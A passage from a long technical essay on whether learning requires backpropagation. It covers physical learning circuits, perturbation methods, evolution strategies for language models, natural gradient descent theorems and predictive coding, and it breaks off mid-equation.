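Guzman, Ciarella and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised and probabilistic learning with Contrastive Local Learning Networks*, simulated a Restricted Kirchhoff Machine with over a million adjustable resistors, 784 units for the pixels of an image and 500 hidden units. It imitates a restricted Boltzmann machine, whose connections run only between a visible and a hidden layer. One copy of the circuit receives a training image while the other generates its own, and each connection changes according to the difference between them. After 30 million updates on black-and-white MNIST digits, the machine reproduced unseen digits about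 as accurately as an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine of the same size. It needed random voltages to generate new digits, since without them it tended to memorise the training images. The simulation assumed ideal transistors, so it did not face the biases that limited the laboratory circuits. Neither machine is usually trained with backpropagation, so the comparison does not show how well the method would perform against backpropagation.

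In *Physical Reinforcement Learning*, Dillavou and Mishra (2025) trained simulated circuits with rewards instead of known targets. The circuits learned to choose among four actions in a four-state problem and to reach a corner of a three-by-three grid, finding an optimal strategy in 8 of 10 runs on each task. Equipment outside the network had to pick the largest output and make occasional random choices. It also had to store the previous state and present it again after the reward arrived, because the circuit learns only while the relevant input is on.

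Spring networks can learn by the same rule. Stern and colleagues trained simulated networks of 512 and 1,024 nodes so that ten imposed strains produced three chosen ones. Adjusting the springs' rest lengths gave slightly more consistent results than adjusting their stiffness. Laboratory versions of these methods exist for elastic networks, memristors (resistors whose resistance depends on past currents) and a commercial D-Wave machine, but Kerjan and colleagues describe all of them as very small.

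### How the layout decides whether training works

Adding components does not help if the push at the output cannot reach them. Wang, Wanjura and Marquardt (2026), in *Dependence of Equilibrium Propagation Training Success on Network Architecture*, simulated networks in which each node is an arrow that can point in any direction and is influenced by the arrows connected to it. They trained four 15-by-15 grids on XOR, which differed only in how many nearby nodes each arrow connected to. The plain square grid barely learned. During training, arrows far from the inputs stopped responding to input changes, which isolated the output. A grid with some extra connections also failed, even though its connections strengthened. Two grids with longer-range connections succeeded, but the better one needed about 20,000 rounds of training, while a network in which every node connected to every other needed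 fewer than 1,000.

Depth was also a problem. On the iris data, accuracy generally fell as the grids became longer, although longer-range connections delayed the decline. On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer and only local connections classified 96.05% of new digits correctly, and a version that reused the same connections across the image reached 98.09%. A linear classifier reached 92.3%. Local wiring can therefore work well, but equilibrium propagation does not guarantee it. It gives the gradient for any suitable network, even if that gradient is too weak or the landscape too rough for training to succeed.

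### Equilibrium propagation on ImageNet

The best evidence that comparing settled states can train a deep network comes from networks run on graphics processors rather than physical circuits. Kerjan and colleagues trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared it with the same architecture trained by backpropagation. A "top-5" error means the correct class was not among the network's five best guesses.

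| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 32.35% | 12.20% | 36 hours |
| Equilibrium propagation, pushes in both directions | 33.81% | 13.23% | 18 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, random push direction | 34.73% | 14.02% | 10 days |

On smaller image collections, the two-sided method matched backpropagation. Both had a top-1 error of 30.1% on CIFAR-100, for example. The gap on ImageNet was only about one percentage point, but the two-sided method took twelve times as long. Physical hardware might avoid much of this extra time by settling on its own. Kerjan and colleagues conclude that the limitations of physical networks may be a greater obstacle to scaling than equilibrium propagation itself.

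The result supports the learning rule at scale, but it is unclear whether hardware could run this network. The processor calculated how the push at the output spread back through each layer, using weights read from memory. The network's total energy also often rose while it settled into the nudged state. The gradient formula still holds at such a state if the energy is flat there, but a passive physical system only moves to lower energy and could not follow the same path.

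### Physics that answers and physics that learns

Physical neural networks often rely on much more digital computation than the name suggests. In physics-aware training, which Wang and colleagues call a hybrid method, a device produces the output, but a computer finds the gradient by backpropagation through a simulation of the device. Any mismatch between the simulation and the device can grow as the system gets larger. The Pennsylvania circuits need no simulation because each component measures its own voltages.

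| System | What produces the output | What produces the learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-aware training | A physical device | Backpropagation through a digital model of the device |
| Pennsylvania circuits | Settling voltages | Electronics at each component, comparing two copies |
| Large transistor circuits, Restricted Kirchhoff Machine | A computer simulating the voltages | A computer simulating the local rule |
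| ImageNet network | A graphics processor | A graphics processor comparing settled states |

Of these, only the Pennsylvania circuits both produce the output and learn by physical means. Even there, engineers designed the learning rule and built it into electronics at every connection. The voltages settle on their own, but comparing the two copies takes a purpose-built circuit that uses far more power.

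Dillavou and colleagues expect the design to scale. They estimate that ordinary chip manufacturing could fit about ten million trainable connections into ten square millimetres, and that each training step would take the same time at any size as long as the voltages still settled quickly enough. But the settling time may grow with the network, and by November 2026 no one had reported a nonlinear version with more than 32 connections.

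### From circuits to brains

The Pennsylvania circuits show that a network can learn a nonlinear task even though no part of it stores a model of the whole or applies the chain rule, and each component responds only to conditions at its own location. A lack of central control is therefore no reason to think that synapses cannot solve at least small credit assignment problems. This kind of learning does not need a shared clock either. The first circuit used one to trigger every update, but in *Desynchronous Learning in a Physics-Driven Learning Network* (2022) a simulated network of 143 connections learned equally well when each connection updated at random times, once the slower rate of updating was taken into account.

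But the circuits rely on features that brains lack. Their transistors carry signals both ways, unlike chemical synapses. The circuits also use a second copy of the whole network, which has no known equivalent in brains. Finally, a supervisor supplies the correct output voltage, while an animal often learns only whether an action went well or badly, and only after a delay.

The difference in scale may matter as much. Dillavou and colleagues point out that a worm with 302 neurons and a human with about 100 billion differ enormously in what they can learn, so a small learning network is a poor guide to how a large one behaves. Their experiment used 32 transistors, whereas a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so it cannot show whether comparing two states would still assign credit correctly across a cortex.

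## Learning by trial and error

The Pennsylvania circuits learn from a push at the output that spreads back through the circuit. One-way synapses would block such a push. A network can learn without one if its parameters vary at random and all of them receive the same number, the change in the loss.

### One number for every parameter

The simplest method changes all the parameters slightly at random, runs the network again, and keeps the change if the loss fell. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) describes perturbation learning in this form. If the random changes are small and equally likely to point in every direction, about half of them lower the loss, and these all point at least partly downhill. The parts perpendicular to the gradient cancel on average, so the average accepted change points directly opposite the gradient.

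Weight perturbation also learns from the changes that made things worse. It multiplies the change in the loss by each parameter's own random change, then divides by the square of the typical size of those changes. The result is an estimate of that parameter's gradient entry. In the two-weight network, the true entries were 40 for *w₁* and 15 for *w₂*. If each weight moves up or down by 0.001 at random, four trials are equally likely:

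| Change in *w₁* | Change in *w₂* | Change in loss | Estimate for *w₁* | Estimate for *w₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.055 | 55 | 55 |
| +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.025 | 25 | −25 |
| −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.025 | 25 | −25 |
| −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.055 | 55 | 55 |
| Average | | 0 | 40 | 15 |

The estimates match the gradient on average, but not on any single trial, and half the trials give *w₂* the wrong sign. The loss responds to both weights at once, so each estimate contains the weight's own slope plus or minus the other weight's slope, which cancels only over many trials. With a million weights, each estimate contains the effects of the 999,999 others as noise.

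### Why a random direction is a poor guide

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space of D parameters, the squared cosines between any direction and D perpendicular axes add up to 1. For a random direction, each squared cosine is therefore 1/D on average. Taking the gradient as one of the axes, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient has a typical size of 1/√D. For a million parameters that is 0.001, or about 0.06 degrees from perpendicular.

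A random step therefore lowers the loss about a thousandth as much as a step of the same length down the gradient. Curvature widens this gap. If the loss curves upwards equally in every direction, curvature adds the same amount to the loss for any two steps of equal length, and that amount grows with the square of the length. The best random step is then a thousand times shorter than the best gradient step and lowers the loss about a millionth as much.

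Averaging over N trials shrinks the noise by a factor of √N, so signal and noise in the estimate are about equal when N reaches D, the number of parameters. Measuring each slope separately takes D + 1 runs. For a million parameters, both methods therefore need on the order of a million runs, while backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass.

Weight perturbation learns more slowly than backpropagation even on handwritten digits. In *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, Inoue (2026) trained a network of about 80,000 parameters. After ten passes through the training images, weight perturbation classified 90.2% of new digits correctly, against 97.4% for backpropagation. Weight perturbation reached about 97% only after some 450,000 updates, or tens of thousands of passes through the images. Networks with five hidden layers reached only 73.1% after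 ten passes, and in one longer run their accuracy improved for a while and then collapsed.

A learner can start making updates before it has an accurate gradient, however, because the errors of many small updates partly cancel. Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, found that the time needed to estimate the gradient accurately grew in proportion to the number of quantities perturbed, as theory predicts. The time needed to reach a given accuracy on the task did not grow in proportion, and it often fell as the networks got larger. Their perturbation methods matched backpropagation's accuracy in networks of up to a million parameters.

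### Perturbing neurons instead of synapses

Node perturbation adds the random change to each neuron's total input. Comparing the losses then gives an estimate of the neuron's error, which is used to calculate the gradient entries for all its incoming weights, as in backpropagation. If the hidden neuron of the two-weight network had a thousand inputs, weight perturbation would have to separate the effects of 1,001 random changes. Node perturbation would have to separate only two, so its estimate would be less noisy.

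Whether perturbing neurons takes fewer random changes than perturbing weights depends on the wiring. A network that Oripov and colleagues used for images has 1,014,874 weights but only 132,106 neuron activations. Its first layer, however, reuses 480 weights across the whole image to produce 37,632 activations, so perturbing the weights there takes fewer random changes. According to Inoue, work by Züge and colleagues showed that weight perturbation can also equal or beat node perturbation, depending on how long a trial lasts and how many dimensions the task really has. A synapse can keep one random change throughout a trial, but noise in a neuron's input changes from moment to moment, so a thousand neurons produce 100,000 random numbers in a hundred moments.

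Learning by trial and error may not require a noise-free run for comparison, which a brain never has. The networks in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) learned at nearly the same speed from two noisy runs as from one clean and one noisy run. The rule used only differences in activity between the runs and did not have to measure the noise.

### Reading many slopes at once

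Changing all the parameters randomly at once mixes their effects on the loss, but oscillating each one at its own frequency makes the effects separable. If *w₁* oscillates with amplitude 0.001 at one frequency and *w₂* with amplitude 0.001 at another, the loss oscillates with amplitude 0.04 at the first frequency and 0.015 at the second. Multiplying the loss by a sine wave at the first frequency and averaging over time gives 0.02, because a sine wave times itself averages one half and the product of sine waves with different frequencies averages zero. Doubling this and dividing by 0.001 gives 40, the slope for *w₁*. Radio engineers call the technique homodyne or lock-in detection, and *Multiplexed gradient descent* (2023) proposed it for training hardware networks. Frequency propagation does the reverse, applying one oscillating push at the output and taking a separate reading at every component.

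In *Gradient descent in materia through homodyne gradient extraction*, Boon, Cassola and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real device at the University of Twente. The device is a patch of silicon with eight electrodes and a disordered network of boron atoms, cooled to 77 kelvin. Seven electrodes take voltages, which serve as inputs or adjustable parameters, and the eighth delivers the output current. Nobody has an exact formula for how the current depends on the voltages. The researchers added a small sine wave to each voltage and extracted the slope of the current with respect to each one from the single output. They then multiplied each slope by the rate at which the loss changes with the current, which they could calculate because they had chosen the loss.

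The device's noise is strongest at low frequencies, which the ordinary method of stepping a voltage up and down relies on. Using fast sine waves avoided that noise and made the variance of the measured slopes about a hundred times smaller. With the sine waves' frequencies 40 hertz apart, one 0.1-second measurement gave all seven slopes as accurately as seven separate measurements. At 10 hertz apart, the signals contaminated one another.

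Gradient descent with these slopes found settings for all 16 logic functions of two inputs, including XOR. In a harder task, three electrodes carried the coordinates of a point, and gradient descent adjusted the other four so that the current would show whether the point lay in an inner sphere or in the shell around it. After training on 300 points, the device classified 94% of 1,000 new points correctly. A genetic algorithm, which breeds better settings from a population of candidates, failed on this task.

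In the experiment, the device combined the seven effects physically, but an external computer separated them and calculated the updates. Boon and colleagues think simple electronics could do this instead. The University of Twente's announcement, however, said that the optimisation takes place in the device and removes the need for digital computers.

Reading slopes in parallel still takes more bandwidth or time as the number of parameters, D, grows. A million parameters spaced 40 hertz apart would occupy 40 million hertz, but the equipment could reach only 1,000 hertz. Fitting them into that range would require a spacing of 0.001 hertz, and separating signals that close takes proportionally longer, more than an hour for one gradient. The seven slopes took no extra time because the researchers already needed 0.1 seconds to average out the noise.

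### Evolution strategies in large language models

Evolution strategies apply weight perturbation to many copies of a network at once. Each copy gets a different random change and a score, and the original network's weights then move by the average of the changes, weighted by how far each score was above or below the mean. Earlier work used thousands of copies for networks with a few million parameters, so the method seemed impractical for language models with billions.

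In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a population of only 30 to fine-tune all the parameters of models with up to eight billion parameters. On a task that involves combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, against 21.4 for the best reinforcement learning method they tried. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation, but its gradient is noisy because it is estimated by sampling answers at random and scoring them, so this result doesn't show that evolution strategies can beat an exact gradient.

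*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that such an update, with a population of 30 copies, moves a model with seven billion parameters about √(7,000,000,000/30), or 15,000, units in irrelevant directions for every unit along the gradient. For much of the training, all 30 copies scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. An accept-or-reject rule would have rejected all the copies and stopped.

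Dailey and colleagues explain this with the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. All random changes have almost exactly the same length, so curvature worsens every copy's score by about the same amount. The remaining differences between the scores show which changes pointed slightly uphill or downhill, and averaging keeps that signal while shrinking the rest. Following only the best of the 30 changes also worked, though less well.

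The million-fold slowdown derived above assumed equal curvature in all directions. In Dailey and colleagues' formula, the penalty for irrelevant movement depends on the population size and on the curvature summed over all directions. If the loss is flat in almost every direction, a network can drift a long way sideways with little increase in loss, and the number of parameters is no longer the right measure of difficulty. Whether such a path still counts as gradient descent depends on the metric. *Hyper-ES*, a 2026 method for the same kind of training, restricts the search to fewer dimensions to limit this drift, which can carry a model far from its original weights.

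The population size needed also depends partly on how answers are scored. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that training with a finely graded score has succeeded with a single random change. If answers count only as right or wrong, two copies often tie, which gives no information.

Fine-tuning is an easy case, however, since backpropagation has already trained these models on enormous amounts of text. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that changes that improve particular tasks are so common near the weights of large trained models that random guessing finds them, and that they become more common as models grow. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar test of 300 random changes to each of 18 models on school mathematics problems. In 12 of the models, some of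 the 20 best changes also helped on new problems. Why good changes are so common near trained weights remains an open question.

Training from random weights is a better test of credit assignment, and it again takes much more computation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from scratch with populations of 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per character-sized unit of text, better than the 3.58 of a Transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. But the two networks had different designs, the Transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent, and the largest population took about 180 times as many processor-hours. A population of 2 did much worse.

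Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, report that their recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every moment of a sequence, memorised a single batch of data in up to 19 times fewer steps than with backpropagation. Each step tested 512 random changes in both directions, which takes 1,024 forward passes. If a backward pass counts the same as a forward pass, the method needed about 27 times as many passes in total, even with 19 times fewer steps. Its advantage is that it uses less memory, because it does not have to store the network's activity at every past moment.

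### The case for brains, and the reply from scaling

Brains have the features this kind of learning needs. Neurons are noisy, synapses fluctuate spontaneously, and chemicals such as dopamine broadcast information about reward to large areas. García Fernández and colleagues argue that the brain uses its own noise to try out variations and reinforces those that work. A synapse would need only its own recent variation and the broadcast signal, so errors would not have to travel backwards and connection strengths would not have to match.

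The brain would also need to remember the variation until the reward arrived. Chaubard's essay *Brains don't backprop* suggests that synapses keep a short trace of recent activity, or that the brain replays its successful variations during sleep. He concedes that others will have to prove this.

The small amount of feedback is the greater difficulty. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. If a reward signal arrived every second, a brain with 100 trillion synapses would receive one number for every 40,000 synapses in its lifetime, too few to measure a single complete gradient. Perturbing its roughly 100 billion neurons instead of its synapses would improve this to one number for every 40 neurons.

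Defenders of learning by perturbation have two good answers. First, a skill may depend on a small circuit, so noise elsewhere would hardly affect the outcome. Inoue cites perturbation models of birdsong, a narrow skill that a young bird practises over and over. Second, perturbation may only have to refine what other processes have built. Evolution could supply much of the starting structure, and Inoue describes artificial networks in which local rules shape the hidden layers while trial and error trains only the output. Flat directions in the loss would help brains as they help language models, but most of the evidence for them comes from networks already trained with backpropagation.

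## Whether every learning rule that works is gradient descent

The steepest way down a loss depends on how one measures distance between parameter settings. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that if an update lowers a loss, and the parameters change continuously or in small enough steps, then some measure of distance makes that update the steepest one. This can apply even to a learner that keeps whichever random changes lower the loss, though such changes usually point almost at right angles to the ordinary gradient.

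### A metric made to fit

The ordinary, or Euclidean, distance between two settings of a pair of weights is √(*d₁*² + *d₂*²), where *d₁* and *d₂* are the differences in each weight. A metric can count the two weights unequally and add a term for their changing together. It consists of a symmetric grid of numbers M, and the squared distance is M₁₁*d₁*² + 2M₁₂*d₁d₂* + M₂₂*d₂*². The grid must be positive definite, which means that every change has a squared distance above zero. The steepest update is the one that lowers the loss most per unit of distance, and for any M it points along

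update = −M⁻¹ × gradient

where M⁻¹ is the inverse of M. The mathematician Shun-ichi Amari introduced this method in 1998 as natural gradient descent. Multiplying both sides by M gives a condition that is easier to check: M times the update must equal the negative gradient.

The two-weight network had gradient entries of 40 for *w₁* and 15 for *w₂*, so its negative gradient *y* is (−40, −15). Suppose a poor rule moves both weights by the same amount and gets the direction of *w₂* wrong, so that its update *g* is (−1, +1). The loss still falls, at a rate of 40 − 15 = 25, which is the product *y*·*g*. For this update the matrix of Shoji and colleagues is

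M = *yy*ᵀ/(*y*·*g*) + *uu*ᵀ

where *yy*ᵀ is the grid of products of the entries of *y*, and *u* is any vector at right angles to *g*, such as (6, 6).

| Entry of M | *yy*ᵀ/25 | *uu*ᵀ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w₁* with *w₁* | 1600/25 = 64 | 36 | 100 |
| *w₁* with *w₂* | 600/25 = 24 | 36 | 60 |
| *w₂* with *w₂* | 225/25 = 9 | 36 | 45 |

Multiplying M by the update gives 100 × (−1) + 60 × 1 = −40 for *w₁*, and 60 × (−1) + 45 × 1 = −15 for *w₂*. These are the entries of the negative gradient, as required.

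The construction works for any number of weights, with one *u* for each direction at right angles to *g*. The first part of M turns *g* into *y*, because the factor *y*·*g* cancels, and the second part turns *g* into zero. The squared distance of any change is a sum of squares, with the first square divided by *y*·*g*. M is therefore positive definite as long as *y*·*g* is positive, meaning that the loss falls.

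In this metric, increasing both weights by 1 covers a distance of 16.3, but moving them by 1 in opposite directions covers only 5. The poor rule's direction now has the shorter distance, and the rule beats the ordinary gradient step.

| Direction of the step | Fall in loss per unit of ordinary distance | Fall in loss per unit of distance under M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient step, (−8, −3) | 42.7 | 3.7 |
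| The poor rule, (−1, +1) | 17.7 | 5.0 |

Shoji and colleagues also proved that every metric that fits a given update has this form. There are infinitely many of them, since (6, 6) could have been any other multiple of (1, 1).

### Systems that run downhill

Mathematicians knew the continuous version of the theorem before anyone applied it to learning. A strict Lyapunov function is a quantity that always decreases as a system moves, until the system comes to rest. In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function* (2012), Tomáš Bárta, Ralph Chill and Eva Fašangová proved that any system with such a function moves by steepest descent of that function in some metric, except at its resting points. Robert McLachlan, Reinout Quispel and Nicolas Robidoux had announced a closely related result in the 1990s in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient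 systems*. Shoji and colleagues, who credit both groups, apply the idea to learning by using the loss as the Lyapunov function. They also extend it to discrete steps, to rules that improve only on average, and to losses that change over time.

One of their examples is a linear system whose parts influence each other asymmetrically. A simple case is

dθ₁/d*t* = −θ₁ − θ₂

dθ₂/d*t* = θ₁ − θ₂

which spirals in towards zero. It fails the test that the two-neuron network failed earlier, because the first speed changes with θ₂ at a rate of −1 and the second changes with θ₁ at a rate of +1. So the motion is not ordinary gradient descent on anything. It does, however, steadily lower ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), so it must be natural gradient descent on that quantity. At the point (1, 0) one metric that fits has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 1 off it. At (0, 1) the diagonal is 1 and 2 and the off-diagonal entry is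 −1.

These grids stay the same however close to zero the two points lie, so at zero the metric would have to match both at once. Bárta proved in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that this failure is general. When a system spirals into a resting point, no metric that makes it gradient descent on a smooth loss can be continuous at that point. Natural gradient descent therefore excludes such systems, but only if the metric must be continuous at the minimum.

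### Learning that goes uphill first

The theorem does not cover every large step. Suppose the curve with two valleys from earlier is the loss of a single parameter. A learner that jumps from 0.9 to −1.05 lowers the loss from 0.10 to −0.10, even though the loss at 0.9 slopes downward in the opposite direction. With one parameter, a metric is a single positive number, which can change the size of a gradient step but not its direction. For jumps like this, Shoji and colleagues replace the gradient with a "discrete gradient", which depends on both the start and the end of the step and need not be the gradient of any loss.

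The theorem can also cover learning rules that temporarily increase the loss. If the loss is always lower than it was a fixed time earlier, its average over a window of that length falls steadily, and the theorem applies to that average.

*Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) tests this by reversing the sign of gradient descent for some synapses. The reversal imitates the brain, where synapses follow diverse rules and the same local signals can strengthen one synapse and weaken another. The paper's smallest model is a chain of two weights whose product should reach a target. If the input and target are both 1 and only the update to *w₂* is reversed, *w₁*² + *w₂*² never changes, so the weights can only move around a circle.

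- From *w₁* = *w₂* = 0.5, the circle is too small to reach any solution. The weights go round forever and the loss swings between 0.28 and 0.78.
- From *w₁* = 2 and *w₂* = 0.2, the loss rises from 0.18 to about 4.6 as the weights swing round. It then falls to zero on the far side of the circle.

Shoji and colleagues can describe the second path as natural gradient descent on a loss averaged over a long enough window. This doesn't work for the first path because the loss there keeps returning to its old values.

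Reversing the sign of the learning rule for some weights did not always harm larger networks. In simulations by Ninou and colleagues, a network with 100 inputs and ten hidden neurons learned faster than with gradient descent when they reversed the rule for one of its 1,010 weights. The advantage shrank as they reversed the rule for more output weights but lasted until half were reversed. Reversals in the first layer were riskier, and in large linear networks they made learning chaotic unless hidden neurons outnumbered inputs by roughly three to one.

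Ninou and colleagues conclude that effective learning need not follow a gradient, though they disagree with Shoji and colleagues less than it seems. Ninou and colleagues relate the update to the gradient by a grid of +1s and −1s, which is not a metric. But whenever the loss is falling, the construction above gives a metric for the same update. The exceptions occur when the loss rises.

### Steepest in which units?

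Ordinary gradient descent already assumes a metric, which is a way of measuring distances between parameter values. In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2020) compare the problem to a hiker who walks at right angles to the contour lines on a map, and who would take a different route if the map were stretched sideways. In theories of the brain, the direction of gradient descent can likewise depend on an arbitrary choice of metric, because the parameters rarely come with an obvious one.

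In one of their examples, a learner adjusts a bell curve to match a fixed one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The learner could store the width of its curve as a standard deviation, a variance (the standard deviation squared), or a precision (1 divided by the variance). It could start with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and follow the list of slopes in each case.

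| How the learner stores the width | Initial speed of the mean | Initial speed of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Variance | +0.125 | −0.002 |
| Precision | +0.125 | −128 |

All three rules lower the same loss, and each is gradient descent in its own coordinates. But one narrows the curve about 65,000 times as fast as another, so the loss alone is not enough to predict how a learner will move.

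Changes to a synapse are even harder to compare when they have different units. A synapse can become stronger by releasing its chemical messenger more reliably or by producing a larger response to each packet of it. The first quantity is a probability and the second may be a voltage, so a step of 0.1 in one has no natural equivalent in the other. Surace and colleagues discuss a model that scaled the response to remove its units and then assumed ordinary distance. The model agreed with the available data, but they doubt that the data could rule out a metric based on metabolic energy use. For instance, a cell might use more energy to raise the release probability from 0.9 to 1 than from 0.5 to 0.6.

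### What is left of the claim that gradient descent emerges

If "gradient descent" allows any metric, then nearly everything that learns in small steps does it. Someone who turns two knobs on a radio until the static fades is doing natural gradient descent on the static. The argument from physics concludes that brains can learn by gradient descent without backpropagation, but under this definition that follows from the mere fact that brains learn. The conclusion no longer depends on equilibrium propagation, reciprocity or any other physical condition, so it doesn't help explain how synapses get their information.

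Blake Richards and Konrad Kording draw a more positive lesson in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients* (2023). *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues, 2023) summarises their point that if synapses change by small amounts and the brain improves, its average update cannot be at right angles to the gradient of whatever is improving. This follows from calculus, because a small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the loss unchanged, and it holds even if nothing in the brain estimates a gradient. It gives researchers a reason to ask how any proposed synaptic rule relates to a gradient, but it cannot favour one mechanism over another, because it is true of every mechanism that works.

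The claim is stronger for the physical methods described earlier. Equilibrium propagation gives the gradient with respect to the system's own parameters, so it predicts the direction of each change.

### The angle between the update and the gradient

Asking how closely a learning rule follows the gradient is more useful than asking whether it does. The angle ψ between the update and the negative gradient measures this. For a small step, cos ψ is the resulting fall in loss divided by the fall from an equally long step along the negative gradient.

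The angle also determines how distorted a metric must be to make the update steepest. The condition number of M is the squared distance of its most expensive unit step divided by that of its cheapest. It is 1 for ordinary distance. Shoji and colleagues proved that for a given angle the smallest possible value is

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|)

| Angle ψ | Share of the steepest fall | Smallest condition number |
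|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1 |
| 30° | 87% | 3 |
| 60° | 50% | 14 |
| 80° | 17% | 131 |
| 89° | 1.7% | 13,100 |

The poor rule for the two-weight network has an angle of 65.6°, so any metric that fits it must have a condition number of at least 21.3. The M built above is within a fraction of a percent of that minimum. The minimum is around four million for a typical random change to a million weights that happens to reduce the loss, and 1 for an exact gradient step, though both count as natural gradient descent.

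The angle also depends on the units, however. Suppose an experimenter records *w₂* in units one-tenth as large. The gradient becomes (40, 1.5), the same physical update becomes (−1, +10), and the angle between the update and the negative gradient grows from 65.6° to 86.4°. Their dot product is still 25, because the fall in the loss does not depend on the units. So changing the units can change the size of the angle, but not whether it is below 90°.

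### Fixing the metric in advance

A metric for a million weights has about 500 billion independent entries, and one update gives only a million equations to determine them. Anyone who chooses a new metric at every step can therefore fit any successful rule. But they need to know the update before they can construct the metric, so the metric only redescribes the update and cannot predict it.

If the metric must stay the same from step to step, two observed steps can refute the claim that a rule is gradient descent. Suppose one symmetric matrix M turns update *g₁* into negative gradient *y₁* and update *g₂* into negative gradient *y₂*. Then *g₁*·*y₂* must equal *g₂*·*y₁*, because both equal *g₁*ᵀM*g₂*. In the spiralling system, the update at (1, 0) is (−1, 1) and the negative gradient is (−1, 0). At (0, 1), the update is (−1, −1) and the negative gradient is (0, −1). Here *g₁*·*y₂* is −1 and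 *g₂*·*y₁* is +1, so no constant metric describes the spiral.

A metric that varies can also be informative if something other than the learning steps determines it, as in coupled learning. For the two separate dividers described earlier, with total conductances of 2 and 20, coupled learning changed the conductances by ±0.15 in both, whereas the gradient entries were ±0.075 and ±0.0075. The update was about 39° from the negative gradient. A metric that weights each squared change in conductance by 1/2 in the first divider and 1/20 in the second accounts for the difference. These weights are the inverses of the total conductances, which an experimenter could measure before training and use to predict the updates from the gradient, so "coupled learning is natural gradient descent" is a real discovery about these circuits.

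Evolutionary biology has a similar metric. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection, Newton's method and the common training algorithms of machine learning in one form, as a force multiplied by a metric, plus bias and noise. He calls this law a mathematical structure, "not an empirical hypothesis", a description that also fits the theorem of Shoji and colleagues. In natural selection, though, the metric is a table of how traits vary together in a population, which biologists can observe. If selection favours longer legs, and animals with longer legs also tend to have longer arms, the equation predicts that arms will lengthen too.

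Surace and colleagues suggest that the size of a synaptic change could be measured by its metabolic cost, or by a version of Weber's law in which changes of equal percentage count as equally large. They also consider Fisher information, which measures how much a change in parameters alters a probability distribution. It has a special status in statistics, but they see no clear reason why natural selection would favour it.

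Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, likewise treat the metric as a penalty on changing parameters, and derive learning rules by minimising the sum of that penalty and the loss over time. They object that Shoji and colleagues assume natural gradient descent is optimal, which in Vastola and colleagues' framework is true only under certain assumptions. If synapses also drift on their own, the path that minimises this total can curve in ways that are not gradient descent on any loss. The existence proof does not rely on optimality, but it does not show that a brain would benefit from using the metric it constructs.

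The choice of loss also needs an independent justification. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) analyses a rule in which synapses respond to the timing of spikes. The rule is noisy gradient descent on one loss under ordinary Euclidean distance, and its noise-free version is natural gradient descent on a different loss.

Pogodin and colleagues propose a way to infer the metric of real synapses from their strengths. Under ordinary gradient descent, many small changes add up, so the total changes across synapses should form a bell curve. If each change is instead proportional to the synapse's current strength, the changes in the logarithm of strength should form a bell curve. Their theory, which assumes that learning changes the synapses only a little, predicts that the shape depends on the metric and the starting strengths but not on the task or the loss.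 They tested this by further training image-recognition networks with known metrics. The changes looked bell-shaped on the scale that matched the metric, and usually much less so on the others.

Several studies have found that the logarithms of synaptic strengths roughly follow a bell curve, and Pogodin and colleagues take this as evidence against ordinary distance. They also examined electron-microscope measurements of dendritic spines, the small bumps on neurons whose size indicates a synapse's strength. Changes proportional to strength could explain the measured sizes, but so could a metric under which strong synapses change less than weak ones, if the synapses had started from a different distribution. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring the same synapses before and after an animal learns a task.

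## How neurons could follow a gradient without backpropagation

Premise 4 of the argument from physics is that brains meet the conditions under which a gradient can reach each parameter, or equivalent conditions. In the two-weight network, the synapse *w₁* would need to receive the hidden neuron's error, 20, or a close enough approximation. Theories of learning in the brain differ mainly over where this error signal comes from and how accurate it has to be.

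### Predictive coding

In a predictive coding network, the connections between two layers carry a prediction of one layer's activity, and error neurons represent the difference between the actual activity and the prediction. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors. During learning, the input and the target output stay fixed while the activity of the layers in between settles to the minimum of this energy. Each synapse then changes in proportion to the receiving neuron's error times the sending neuron's activity.

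For the two-weight network, with the output held at its target of 7 and the hidden activity written as *h*, the energy is

½(*h* − 3)² + ½(7 − 4*h*)²

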